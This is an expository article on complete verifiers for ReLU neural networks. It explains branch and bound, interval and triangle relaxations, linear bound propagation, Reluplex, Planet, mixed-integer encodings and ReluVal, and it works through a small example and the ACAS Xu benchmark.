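# Branch and bound as a common description of complete neural network verifiers

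## The verification problem and the branch-and-bound procedure

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network satisfies a stated property on every input in some set, or finding an input that violates it. For example, the property may be that an image classifier keeps the same label when every pixel changes slightly, or that a collision-avoidance network never advises a turn towards an approaching aircraft. Testing can expose a failure but cannot rule one out, since the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. Given enough time, a complete verifier will either prove the property or find a counterexample. Since 2017 researchers have described most complete verifiers as versions of one procedure, branch and bound. The procedure computes a guaranteed limit on how bad the network's output can get over the whole set. If this limit is too loose to settle the question,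 the procedure splits the problem into smaller ones and repeats the process on each.

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a ReLU network as a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and then either leaves the entries unchanged or applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each one. A ReLU is in its active phase when its output equals its input and in its inactive phase when its output is zero. If the phase of every ReLU is fixed, each output of the network is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network's function is therefore piecewise linear, with a new piece wherever some ReLU changes phase.

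### From a property to the sign of a minimum

A verification problem consists of a network, an input region and a property. The input region is the set of inputs on which the property must hold, usually a box that gives each input coordinate a lower and an upper limit. The property is a statement about the network's output, made up of linear inequalities joined by AND and OR.

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce every such problem to one canonical form. For a single inequality, cᵀy > b, on the output vector y, an extra layer with weights c and bias −b makes the network output cᵀy − b, and the property holds exactly when this number is positive on the whole input region. For several inequalities joined by AND, the new output is the smallest of the corresponding numbers; for OR it is the largest. ReLU layers can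 compute both, because max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q) and min(p, q) = −max(−p, −q). The resulting network has a single output, the margin function f. The property is true if the minimum of f over the input region is positive. Otherwise the region contains a counterexample, an input at which f is not positive. Earlier work had to split a property with several OR clauses into separate queries, but the canonical form needs only one.

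Robustness of a classifier is the standard case. A classifier computes one score per class and answers with the class that has the highest score. Let a be an image with correct class c, and let the input region contain all images that differ from a by at most ε in every pixel. The property is that the score y_c stays above every other score, so the margin function is

f(x) = min over i ≠ c of (y_c(x) − y_i(x)).

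Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, define robustness this way, as a positive minimum of the score differences. Subtracting the scores inside the network can give a tighter bound than separately finding a lower limit for y_c and an upper limit for y_i and then subtracting, because the two extremes may occur at different images. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, point out that subtracting the two rows of weights in the last layer improves the bound.

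A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the methods work:

f(x) = 2.25 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − 0.5·ReLU(x1 − x2), on the box −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.

One can think of it as the margin between a class whose score is always 2.25 and a class whose score is the sum of the two ReLU terms, for all inputs within ε = 1 of the origin. The task is to prove that f is positive. With two ReLUs there are only four combinations of phases, and on each of them f is linear, so its minimum lies at a corner of the corresponding piece of the box:

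| ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | f on this piece | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2.25 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | 0.25 at (1, 1) |
| active | inactive | 2.25 − x1 − x2 | 0.25 at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | 2.25 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 1.25 at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | 2.25 | 2.25 everywhere |

The true minimum is 0.25, so the property holds.

### Why the minimum is hard to find

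Each row of the table is a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear inequalities and can be solved in polynomial time. The table for a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N rows. That is about a quadrillion at N = 50, and image classifiers have thousands of ReLUs. Solving every row is therefore infeasible in general, and complexity theory makes it unlikely that any method is fast on every network.

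*Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced one of the first verifiers for ReLU networks, states that deciding whether some input satisfies given linear constraints on a network's input and output is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the original proof, though not in the result. The argument that the problem is in NP used the input itself as the short proof of a "yes", without showing that its numbers can be written with few enough digits. The argument for hardness relied on a small subnetwork that was meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1 but accepts every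 input between them.

Their corrected proof of membership in NP uses the ReLU phases. A "yes" answer has a short proof that lists the phase of every ReLU, because once the phases are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs and not from the continuous inputs.

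For the second half they encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy m clauses, each a choice between three variables or negated variables. One hidden layer is enough. In canonical form, with every input xᵢ between 0 and 1, their network amounts to

f(x) = n/2 − Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] + Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ(x)),

where sⱼ adds up xᵢ for each plain variable in clause j and 1 − xᵢ for each negated one. The bracket equals the distance of xᵢ from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. The first two terms therefore cancel when all inputs are 0 or 1 and leave something positive otherwise. At such a corner, the term for clause j is zero if one of the clause's three options is true, and 1 if none is. The minimum of f is thus 0 when the formula has a solution and positive when it has none. A fast method for deciding the sign of the minimum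 would be a fast method for 3-SAT.

Proving a property means showing that no counterexample exists, and this problem is in coNP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several forms of robustness are coNP-complete for ReLU networks, and Bollig shows the same for the wider class of properties that quantify over all inputs. A single counterexample is enough to refute a property, but there may be no short proof that a property holds.

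Verification can be hard even for narrow networks. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only a few ReLUs per layer, but any number of layers. The problem is easy with one ReLU per layer and NP-complete with four, while the cases of two and three remain open. They also prove that with four ReLUs per layer, even approximating the minimum to within a certain constant is NP-hard. These results concern the worst case, so methods such as branch and bound may still be fast on many networks of practical interest.

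### Sound, complete and incomplete methods

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Two kinds of method need less computation but can give only one of the two possible answers, proved or refuted. One kind, an attack, searches for a counterexample, for instance by following the gradient of f downhill. It can refute a false property, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove the property, and treating that failure as a proof would be unsound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) therefore classes methods that can only refute as unsound.

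An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the minimum of f. If the bound is positive, the property is true. Otherwise, either the property is false or the bound is too loose to prove it, and the bound alone doesn't determine which. Branch and bound combines an attack with an incomplete verifier and adds splitting, which makes the combination complete.

### Lower bounds from intervals and triangles

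Interval arithmetic gives the simplest lower bound. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every quantity through the network, layer by layer. For the lower limit of a weighted sum, one takes the lower limit of each term with a positive weight and the upper limit of each term with a negative weight; the upper limit reverses the choice. In the example x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and

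f ≥ 2.25 − 2 − 0.5·2 = −0.75.

The bound is far below the true value of 0.25 because it combines two extremes that cannot occur together. If x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both equaled 2, x1 would be 2, which is outside the box.

Even so, the calculation yields a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input of every hidden ReLU. Better methods need these values, called intermediate bounds. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is active on the entire input region; if u is at most 0, it is inactive throughout. In either case the ReLU is stable, and a verifier can replace it exactly with a linear function. A ReLU is unstable if l is below 0 and u is above 0, so both phases remain possible. Both ReLUs in the example are unstable, with l = −2 and u = 2.

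Only unstable ReLUs call for approximation. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaces each of them by linear inequalities between its input z and its output h. Two are obvious, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. The third limits h from above. Since the graph of a ReLU bends upwards, between l and u it never rises above the straight line that joins its end points (l, 0) and (u, u). This chord climbs by u over a distance of u − l, so its slope is u/(u − l), and it passes through zero at z = l. Hence

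h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Together the three inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which contains the graph of the ReLU and many other points. Such an enlarged problem is a relaxation. It allows every behaviour of the network and some others, so its minimum cannot be higher than the true one. Salman and colleagues confirm that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU is tighter than the triangle, but the triangle's tightness depends on the intermediate bounds. The largest vertical gap between the ReLU and the chord, at z = 0, is −l·u/(u − l), and it shrinks as l or u approaches zero.

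With l = −2 and u = 2 the chord is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Write h1 and h2 for the outputs of the two ReLUs. The relaxed problem is to minimise 2.25 − h1 − 0.5·h2 over the box and the two triangles, which is a linear program. Both outputs enter with a negative sign, so at the minimum both lie on their chords:

f ≥ 2.25 − ((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) − 0.5·((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = 0.75 − 0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2.

The right-hand side is smallest on the box at (1, 1), where it equals −0.25. This bound is 0.5 higher than the one from interval arithmetic but still doesn't prove the property. At (1, 1) the first ReLU has input 2, where the chord is exact. The second has input 0 and a true output of 0, but the chord allows an output of 1. Multiplied by the weight 0.5, this error accounts for the whole difference between −0.25 and 0.25.

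In a deeper network, the intermediate bounds of one layer depend on the relaxation of the layers before it. Ehlers begins with interval arithmetic, then tightens the bounds by solving two linear programs for each node, one that minimises its value and one that maximises it. The new bounds give smaller triangles, and the process can be repeated. Salman and colleagues remark that a large network may require millions of these programs. Solving the relaxed problem exactly in their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

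### Linear bound propagation

The calculation with the two chords did not in fact require a solver for linear programs. It replaced each ReLU by one line and then read the minimum off a linear function of the inputs. Linear bound propagation does the same for networks of any depth. Zhang and colleagues give a general version under the name CROWN, which proceeds from the output back to the input:

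1. Write f as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. For each ReLU with a negative weight, substitute a line that lies above it, the chord. For each ReLU with a positive weight, substitute a line that lies below it. Stable ReLUs keep their exact linear form.
3. Express the inputs of these ReLUs through the outputs of the layer before, and collect the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
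5. Minimise the resulting linear function over the box by setting each input to its lower limit if its weight is positive and to its upper limit if its weight is negative.

For a box of radius ε, the closed form of step 5 is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example this is 0.75 − 1·(0.75 + 0.25) = −0.25, the same as the minimum of the linear program.

The two agree here because both ReLUs have negative weights, so only the chords matter. A positive weight requires a lower bound on the ReLU. The triangle provides two, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, but linear bound propagation can use only one, h ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. This heuristic can give a loose bound. For the function ReLU(x1 + x2) alone, on the same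 box, it sets α = 1 and gives the lower bound −2. Setting α = ½, the slope of the chord, gives −1, and α = 0 gives 0, which is both the triangle's bound and the true minimum. In general, linear bound propagation gives a bound no better than that of the linear program with the same intermediate bounds, and its quality depends on the choice of slopes.

The method's advantage is speed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a network with m layers of n neurons requires on the order of m²n³ operations, including the intermediate bounds of all layers, which are found by applying the same backward calculation to each hidden neuron. The work consists of matrix products like those in an ordinary evaluation of the network. Their program needed about a minute on a single processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons, while solving a linear program for every neuron was orders of magnitude slower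 on small networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which introduced the earlier method Fast-Lin with equal slopes above and below, also reports a speedup of two orders of magnitude or more over methods based on linear programs, with bounds of similar quality. The figures date from 2018, but matrix products are still faster to compute than linear programs are to solve. This speed is especially important for branch and bound because the procedure computes a new bound for every subproblem.

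### The branch-and-bound procedure

Better relaxations of single ReLUs cannot close the gap on their own. Salman and colleagues compared the best relaxation of this type with a fast approximate one on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. The best relaxation only slightly raised the largest ε for which robustness could be proved, while an attack found its first counterexamples at values 1.5 to 5 times larger. Neither an attack nor a relaxation gives an answer for values of ε in between. Splitting the problem gives an answer there because relaxations become tighter on smaller problems.

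The procedure below keeps a list of open subproblems. A subproblem is the original problem restricted by the splits made so far.

```
 1  open ← empty list
 2  new  ← [the original problem]
 3  repeat
 4      for each subproblem P in new
 5          L ← a lower bound on f over P                     (bound)
 6          if L > 0, or no input satisfies the splits of P
 7              discard P                                     (prune)
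 8          else
 9              evaluate f at one or more inputs in P
10              if f(x) ≤ 0 at one of them, return x          (stop: false)
11              add (L, P) to open
12      if open is empty, return "proved"                     (stop: true)
13      take one subproblem P out of open                     (pick)
14      new ← subproblems that together cover P               (split)
```

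Bunel and colleagues compare verifiers by their choices for three parts of this scheme. The bounding method in line 5 can be any sound lower bound, such as interval arithmetic, the triangle relaxation or linear bound propagation. The search order in line 13 determines which open subproblem comes next, and the branching rule in line 14 determines how to divide it. ReLU splitting creates one subproblem for each phase of an unstable ReLU, which is then linear in both. Input splitting cuts the box in two along one input dimension, which narrows the intermediate bounds throughout the network. Under any branching rule, the subproblems must together cover all of P, or the final "proved" would be unsound. ReLU splitting guarantees that a run ends if the verifier solves the exact linear program once all phases are fixed. Bunel and colleagues use this scheme to support their claim that several verifiers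 built on quite different principles were already branch and bound.

Bunel and colleagues trace branch and bound to Land and Doig, who proposed it in 1960 for linear programs in which some variables must be integers. In its original role, the procedure finds the minimum itself. It tracks an upper bound on the minimum, which is the lowest value of f found so far, and a global lower bound, which is the smallest lower bound among the subproblems that together cover the input region. It discards any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds the upper bound, and it stops when the two bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

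Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, so a verifier can set the upper bound to 0 from the start. It can then discard every subproblem with a positive lower bound and stop as soon as it finds an input with f(x) ≤ 0. This can avoid a lot of computation. Suppose the lowest value found so far is 0.25 and a subproblem has a lower bound of 0.1. A verifier can discard this subproblem because its lower bound is positive, but a search for the exact minimum must keep dividing it because it may contain a value between 0.1 and 0.25.

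Branch and bound saves more work over plain enumeration when it prunes earlier. In a network with N unstable ReLUs, a subproblem with k of them split covers up to 2^(N−k) combinations of phases, and a single positive bound proves the property for all of them. If the bounds become positive only when nearly every ReLU has a fixed phase, the procedure is no faster than enumeration. The hardness results imply that such cases exist unless P = NP.

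On the running example one split is enough. The first pass through the loop gives L = −0.25 for the original problem. A natural input to try in line 9 is (1, 1), where the linear bound is lowest, but f(1, 1) = 0.25 is not a counterexample, so the problem goes on the open list. Now split the second ReLU, the one with input x1 − x2. In the active phase its output is exactly x1 − x2, and only the first ReLU still needs its chord:

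f ≥ 2.25 − ((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) = 1.25 − x1 ≥ 0.25.

In the inactive phase its output is zero, and f ≥ 1.25 − (x1 + x2)/2 ≥ 0.25. Both bounds are positive, so the procedure discards both subproblems. The open list is then empty, and the procedure returns "proved" after three bound computations.

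## Reluplex, Planet and mixed-integer solvers as branch and bound

By 2017, complete verifiers for ReLU networks had come out of two fields. Reluplex and Planet came from formal verification, where solvers search for values that satisfy a logical formula. Other verifiers came from optimisation and used general-purpose solvers for mixed-integer programs, which are linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Bunel and colleagues argued in their 2017 preprint that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of branch and bound. In 2020 Bunel and colleagues repeated the claim in a longer article that starts from the mixed-integer form of the problem.

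Reluplex and Planet search for a counterexample instead of computing a lower bound on f. A counterexample consists of values for all inputs, hidden units and outputs that satisfy the network's equations and the condition f ≤ 0. If no point in a subproblem's relaxation satisfies this condition, the minimum of f over the relaxation is positive, and the verifier can discard the subproblem. If some point does, the minimum is 0 or less, and the subproblem stays open. A feasibility check therefore prunes the same subproblems as a lower bound from the same relaxation, but it shows only whether that bound is positive.

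### Reluplex

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Such a solver has one component that makes yes-or-no decisions and another that checks whether they are compatible with a theory, here real arithmetic. Deciding the phase of every ReLU this way would mean enumerating the combinations of phases, so Reluplex delays these decisions as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, the classical algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs whose phase is undecided.

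Each ReLU becomes two variables, its input z and its output h. Every variable has a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. The current values always satisfy the linear equations of the network, but they may lie outside their bounds, and h may differ from ReLU(z). The program repairs these violations one at a time:

1. If a variable lies outside its bounds, the program moves it back inside and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. If no other variable has room to move, the subproblem contains no counterexample.
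2. If all bounds hold but some ReLU has h ≠ max(0, z), the program changes h or z to make them agree. This may push another variable outside its bounds, which leads back to step 1.
3. If all bounds and all ReLUs hold, the current values describe a counterexample, and the run ends.
4. If the program has repaired the same ReLU too often, it splits that ReLU into one subproblem with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.

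*Reluplex* set the limit at five repairs in its experiments, a number found by trial. Sometimes repairs make splitting unnecessary. In one of the paper's examples, a network with two ReLUs has an output equal to its input on [0, 1], and the program looks for an output of at least 0.5. It raises the output to 0.5, repairs one ReLU, restores the bounds and finds the input 0.5 without splitting.

When the property is true, the repairs cannot reach a counterexample because none exists. In the running example, let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 be the inputs of the two ReLUs, and h1 and h2 their outputs. All values start at 0, where f = 2.25. To bring f to 0, the program can raise h1 to its upper bound of 2 and h2 to 0.5. Both ReLUs are now wrong, since z1 and z2 are still 0. Setting z1 to 2 repairs the first ReLU and moves the input to (1, 1), where z2 is still 0. Setting z2 to 0.5 repairs the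 second ReLU but moves the input to, say, (1, 0.5), where z1 is only 1.5 and the first ReLU is wrong again. Such repairs could go on forever, so the limit is needed to guarantee that the run ends.

Step 1 detects a contradiction only among the linear constraints, so these constraints serve as the relaxation. For an unstable ReLU, Bunel and colleagues list them as h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u. The worked example in *Reluplex* omits h ≥ z. The chord of the triangle relaxation is missing, so h can be as large as u for any z. In the running example, both ReLU outputs can reach 2 at any input, so the bound is −0.75, no better than with interval arithmetic. Splitting the second ReLU gives a bound of 0.25 in its inactive phase, but the active phase still allows h1 = h2 = 2 at the input (1, −1), where f would be −0.75. Splitting the first ReLU within this active phase raises the bounds to 0.25 and 1.25.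 The proof therefore takes two splits and five bound computations with this relaxation, compared with one split and three bound computations with the chord.

Reluplex partly makes up for this weakness by tightening bounds during the search. Each linear equation expresses one variable through others, so the bounds of the others imply bounds on it. If the new bounds leave only one phase possible, the ReLU needs no split. *Reluplex* tested the method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and splitting on about 10% of them was often enough for tightening to fix the phases of the rest. Proving one property on 41 of the networks still took about 1.5 million splits in total, with the maximum depth of nested splits averaging 47 per run. The program ran out of time on the other four networks.

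### Planet

Planet, the verifier that Ehlers built around the triangle relaxation, uses a SAT solver (a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) to assign phases explicitly from the start. Before each new choice, Planet passes the known bounds through the network, in time linear in the network's size, to check whether the phases chosen so far force the phase of any other unit. It then solves a linear program that contains the chosen phases, a triangle for every ReLU that is still open, and the condition f ≤ 0. If the linear program has no solution, Planet rejects this combination of phases and every extension of it, and the SAT solver backtracks. Otherwise the SAT solver chooses another phase. For max-pooling units, which output the largest of several inputs, the SAT solver chooses which input is the largest.

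In branch-and-bound terms, a partial choice of phases is a subproblem, and the linear program supplies the bound. On the running example, the minimum of the triangle relaxation is −0.25, so the linear program with the condition f ≤ 0 has a solution. Fixing the second ReLU in either phase raises the bound to 0.25, and the linear program then has no solution. The SAT solver has no combination of phases left to try, and the run ends with a proof.

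Planet reports a counterexample only when every unit has a phase, because the linear program does not describe the network exactly until then. It does not evaluate f at inputs it comes across earlier. This gap is easy to see when Planet is viewed as branch and bound, and because of it Planet failed to refute any of the false ACAS Xu properties in the tests of Bunel and colleagues.

Planet chooses the next ReLU using the heuristic of MiniSat, the SAT solver inside it, which favours variables that took part in recent contradictions. Bunel and colleagues are therefore not quite right to write that Planet has no heuristic for this choice, but MiniSat's heuristic does not estimate how much a split would raise the bound on f.

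### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program can express the phase of a ReLU as a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For an unstable ReLU with intermediate bounds l and u, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace h = ReLU(z) by

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 0, the constraint h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0. The last inequality becomes h ≤ z − l, which has no effect because z is never below l. If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, so h must equal z, while h ≤ u·a only repeats the upper bound. This is the big-M encoding, named after the large constant M that often replaces u and −l.

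The encoding is exact, and the only part of it that is not linear is the requirement that a be a whole number. Dropping this requirement, so that a can take any value between 0 and 1, gives a linear program. The two upper limits on h are then u·a, which rises with a, and z − l·(1 − a), which falls with a because l is negative. The largest possible h lies where they meet:

u·a = z − l·(1 − a), so a = (z − l)/(u − l) and h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

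This is the chord, which forms the triangle relaxation together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, as both Tjeng and colleagues and Bunel and colleagues point out. A mixed-integer solver given the big-M encoding therefore starts from the same bound as Planet.

The solver then runs its own branch and bound, which *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) describes as the most common algorithm for such programs. It solves the linear program, picks an integer variable with a fractional value, and creates one subproblem for each integer value. In the running example, the relaxed minimum of −0.25 lies at the input (1, 1), with a = 1 for the first ReLU and a = ½ for the second. Only the second value is fractional, so the solver branches on it. Setting it to 0 or 1 fixes the phase of the second ReLU, which is the same split as in the hand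 calculation and gives the same bounds.

Because l and u appear in the constraints, loose intermediate bounds weaken the relaxation. Several earlier verifiers replaced both by M = max(−l, u). With l = −2 and u = 8, this allows outputs up to 4 at z = 0, where the chord allows up to 1.6 and the true value is 0. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs, for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. With separate l and u, the solver explored an average of 1.91 subproblems per image and a median of 0, so at least half of the images needed no search tree. With a single M, the average rose to 1,279 subproblems. The time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour, most of it spent computing the intermediate bounds.

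The region used for the intermediate bounds also mattered. Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds only for inputs near the given image, which left an average of 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs unstable. When they computed them for all possible images instead, the average number of subproblems was 650. They halved the time needed for the bounds by starting with interval arithmetic and solving linear programs only for ReLUs whose phase was still undecided.

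The stopping rule depends on whether the solver looks for any solution with f ≤ 0 or minimises f. Bunel and colleagues minimise f and stop the solver as soon as it finds a negative value. When they looked only for a solution with f ≤ 0, the solver sometimes returned a false counterexample with f = 0, which they attribute to the large constants. A solver accepts a as 0 when it is only very close to 0. If u is 10,000 and a is 0.00001, the constraint h ≤ u·a permits an output of 0.1 from a ReLU that should be inactive.

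### How well the description fits

The parts of the three methods correspond as follows:

| Part | Reluplex | Planet | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation of an unstable ReLU | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u | triangle | triangle, from big-M with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 |
| Bound on the running example | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Split | two phases of a ReLU | two phases of a ReLU | a = 0 or a = 1 |
| Choice of ReLU | one that reaches five repairs | heuristic of the SAT solver | solver's own rule |
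| Search order | depth first, with backtracking | depth first, with backtracking | solver's own rule |
| Stops with "false" | all bounds and ReLUs hold | all phases fixed and the linear program has a solution | solution with f below 0 |
| Stops with "proved" | contradiction in every subproblem | no combination of phases left | minimum of f is positive |

Such a table is mainly useful for finding parts that solvers could exchange. Ehlers had already done this with Planet's relaxation. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi was too slow to be practical on 500 collision-avoidance problems, but after Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints to its input, it was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. Bunel and colleagues noticed that Planet builds its triangles only once per run. They kept Planet's relaxation and its way of splitting but recomputed the intermediate bounds for every subproblem, and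 this version clearly outperformed Planet on the ACAS Xu problems.

The description has since become standard. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes most modern verifiers as branch and bound because they combine case splitting with bound propagation. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, instead classify methods by whether they rely on reachability, optimisation or search. They place Reluplex, Planet and the verifier of Bunel and colleagues under search combined with optimisation, but the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues under optimisation alone. The difference is only in how the search is counted, since the mixed-integer solver performs it internally.

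A more serious limitation is that the relaxation, the split and the search order do not determine how many subproblems a run needs. Each method has a further mechanism that can prove the property in the running example without any split, although going by the table, Reluplex should need two splits and the other two methods one.

For Reluplex this mechanism is bound tightening, which also uses the condition f ≤ 0. In the example, the condition means that h1 + 0.5·h2 ≥ 2.25. Since h2 is at most 2, h1 must be at least 1.25, so the first ReLU is active at any counterexample. Since h1 is at most 2, h2 must be at least 0.5, so the second is active too. With both phases fixed, f = 2.25 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. This is at least 0.25 on the box, which contradicts f ≤ 0.

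Planet uses the same condition when it computes its intermediate bounds before the search. The two chords gave f ≥ 0.75 − 0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2, so f ≤ 0 requires 3·x1 + x2 ≥ 3. Within the box this leaves a small triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (⅔, 1). There z1 is at least 1, which makes the first ReLU active, and z2 lies between −⅓ and 1, which lowers the second chord to h2 ≤ 0.75·z2 + 0.25. The new relaxation gives

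f ≥ 2.25 − (x1 + x2) − 0.5·(0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.25) = 2.125 − 1.375·x1 − 0.625·x2 ≥ 0.125,

and again no counterexample can exist. The calculation is valid only for inputs that might have been counterexamples. It proves that f is positive, but a number obtained in this way is not in general a lower bound on f over the whole input region.

Mixed-integer solvers can add cuts: linear inequalities that every true solution satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. Tjeng and colleagues note that the big-M encoding gives the tightest relaxation when nothing is known about z beyond l and u, but that further constraints can help when z is a weighted sum of variables with known bounds. In the example x1 is at most 1, so ReLU(x1 − x2) can never exceed 1 − x2. Adding the cut h2 ≤ 1 − x2 to the chord of the first ReLU gives

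f ≥ 2.25 − ((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) − 0.5·(1 − x2) = 0.75 − 0.5·x1 ≥ 0.25,

which is the true minimum. Solvers also run a presolve phase, in which they tighten bounds and fix variables before they branch. A comparison of relaxations and branching rules misses all this work.

The branch-and-bound description also leaves out what a verifier carries over from one subproblem to the next. In Reluplex, a split changes a single bound, and the simplex calculation continues from its current values. Planet looks for a solution of its linear program with small outputs at the open ReLUs, because many of these outputs then equal their true values. It stores the corresponding phases as compatible and skips the linear program if the SAT solver later chooses them.

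Both tools also analyse which splits caused a contradiction. Bunel and colleagues mention this as additional pruning, but it goes beyond basic branch and bound, which discards a subproblem only because of its own bound or splits. A learned conflict can rule out a subproblem before the verifier computes a bound for it, though *DeepCDCL* (2024) remarks that the technique had not yet been well adapted to neural networks. Proofs from SMT-style verifiers also contain more than splits and bounds. *PICID* (2025) describes them as trees of ReLU splits in which each leaf has a vector certifying the contradiction there, and each node has lemmas justifying the bounds tightened at that point.

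## ReluVal: splitting the input region

Reluplex, Planet and the mixed-integer solvers all divide a problem by fixing ReLU phases. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, which divides the input box instead. ReluVal computes bounds with a form of interval arithmetic and needs no solver. Where a bound is too loose, it cuts the box in half and computes a new bound for each half. Its main test was on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, on which Reluplex had been tried a year earlier.

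### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu uses measurements of its own aircraft and of an approaching one, the intruder, to choose among five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The original design looks up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for current avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how neural networks were trained to approximate the table. Dividing the table among several small networks made them as fast as the original lookups, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

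There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and five outputs, one score for each piece of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. If y_COC is the score for "clear of conflict", the margin function is the largest difference y_COC − y_i over the other four scores y_i.

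These networks became the standard test case partly because they posed a real safety question that earlier certification work could not settle, even with 1.5 million simulated encounters. With 300 ReLUs each, they were also too hard for general-purpose solvers but not for specialised ones. *Reluplex* supplied ten properties with running times, which gave later tools a baseline for comparison. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still list ACAS Xu among the benchmarks. The networks are only an early prototype, however. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the system's logic as lookup tables and the networks as one earlier attempt to compress them.

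### Symbolic intervals

Plain interval arithmetic is loose because it ignores that all neurons depend on the same inputs. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the output ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), for x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. The first term lies between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11, so interval arithmetic places the output between 0 and 22. But both ReLUs are always active here, so the output is exactly x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. Only the second calculation proves a property that requires the output to be at most 20.

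A symbolic interval keeps this kind of information. It consists of two linear expressions in the inputs, one that is never above the neuron's value and one that is never below it. ReluVal computes them from the first layer to the last:

1. In the first layer, both expressions equal the neuron's weighted sum of the inputs.
2. In later layers, the upper expression combines the previous layer's upper expressions where the weight is positive and its lower expressions where the weight is negative. The lower expression does the reverse.
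3. At a stable ReLU, both expressions stay as they are if it is active and become 0 if it is inactive.
4. At an unstable ReLU, the lower expression becomes 0. The upper expression stays if it is nowhere negative on the box. Otherwise its largest value, a constant, replaces it.

Step 4 loses most of the precision. Once a constant replaces the expression, the bounds for later layers can't account for how the neuron depends on the inputs. For a ReLU in the first layer, the constant is the limit h ≤ u that Reluplex also uses, so ReluVal's first bound on the running example is again −0.75. Liu and colleagues describe the successor, Neurify, which replaces the constant with a sloped line, removing about 60% more of the error.

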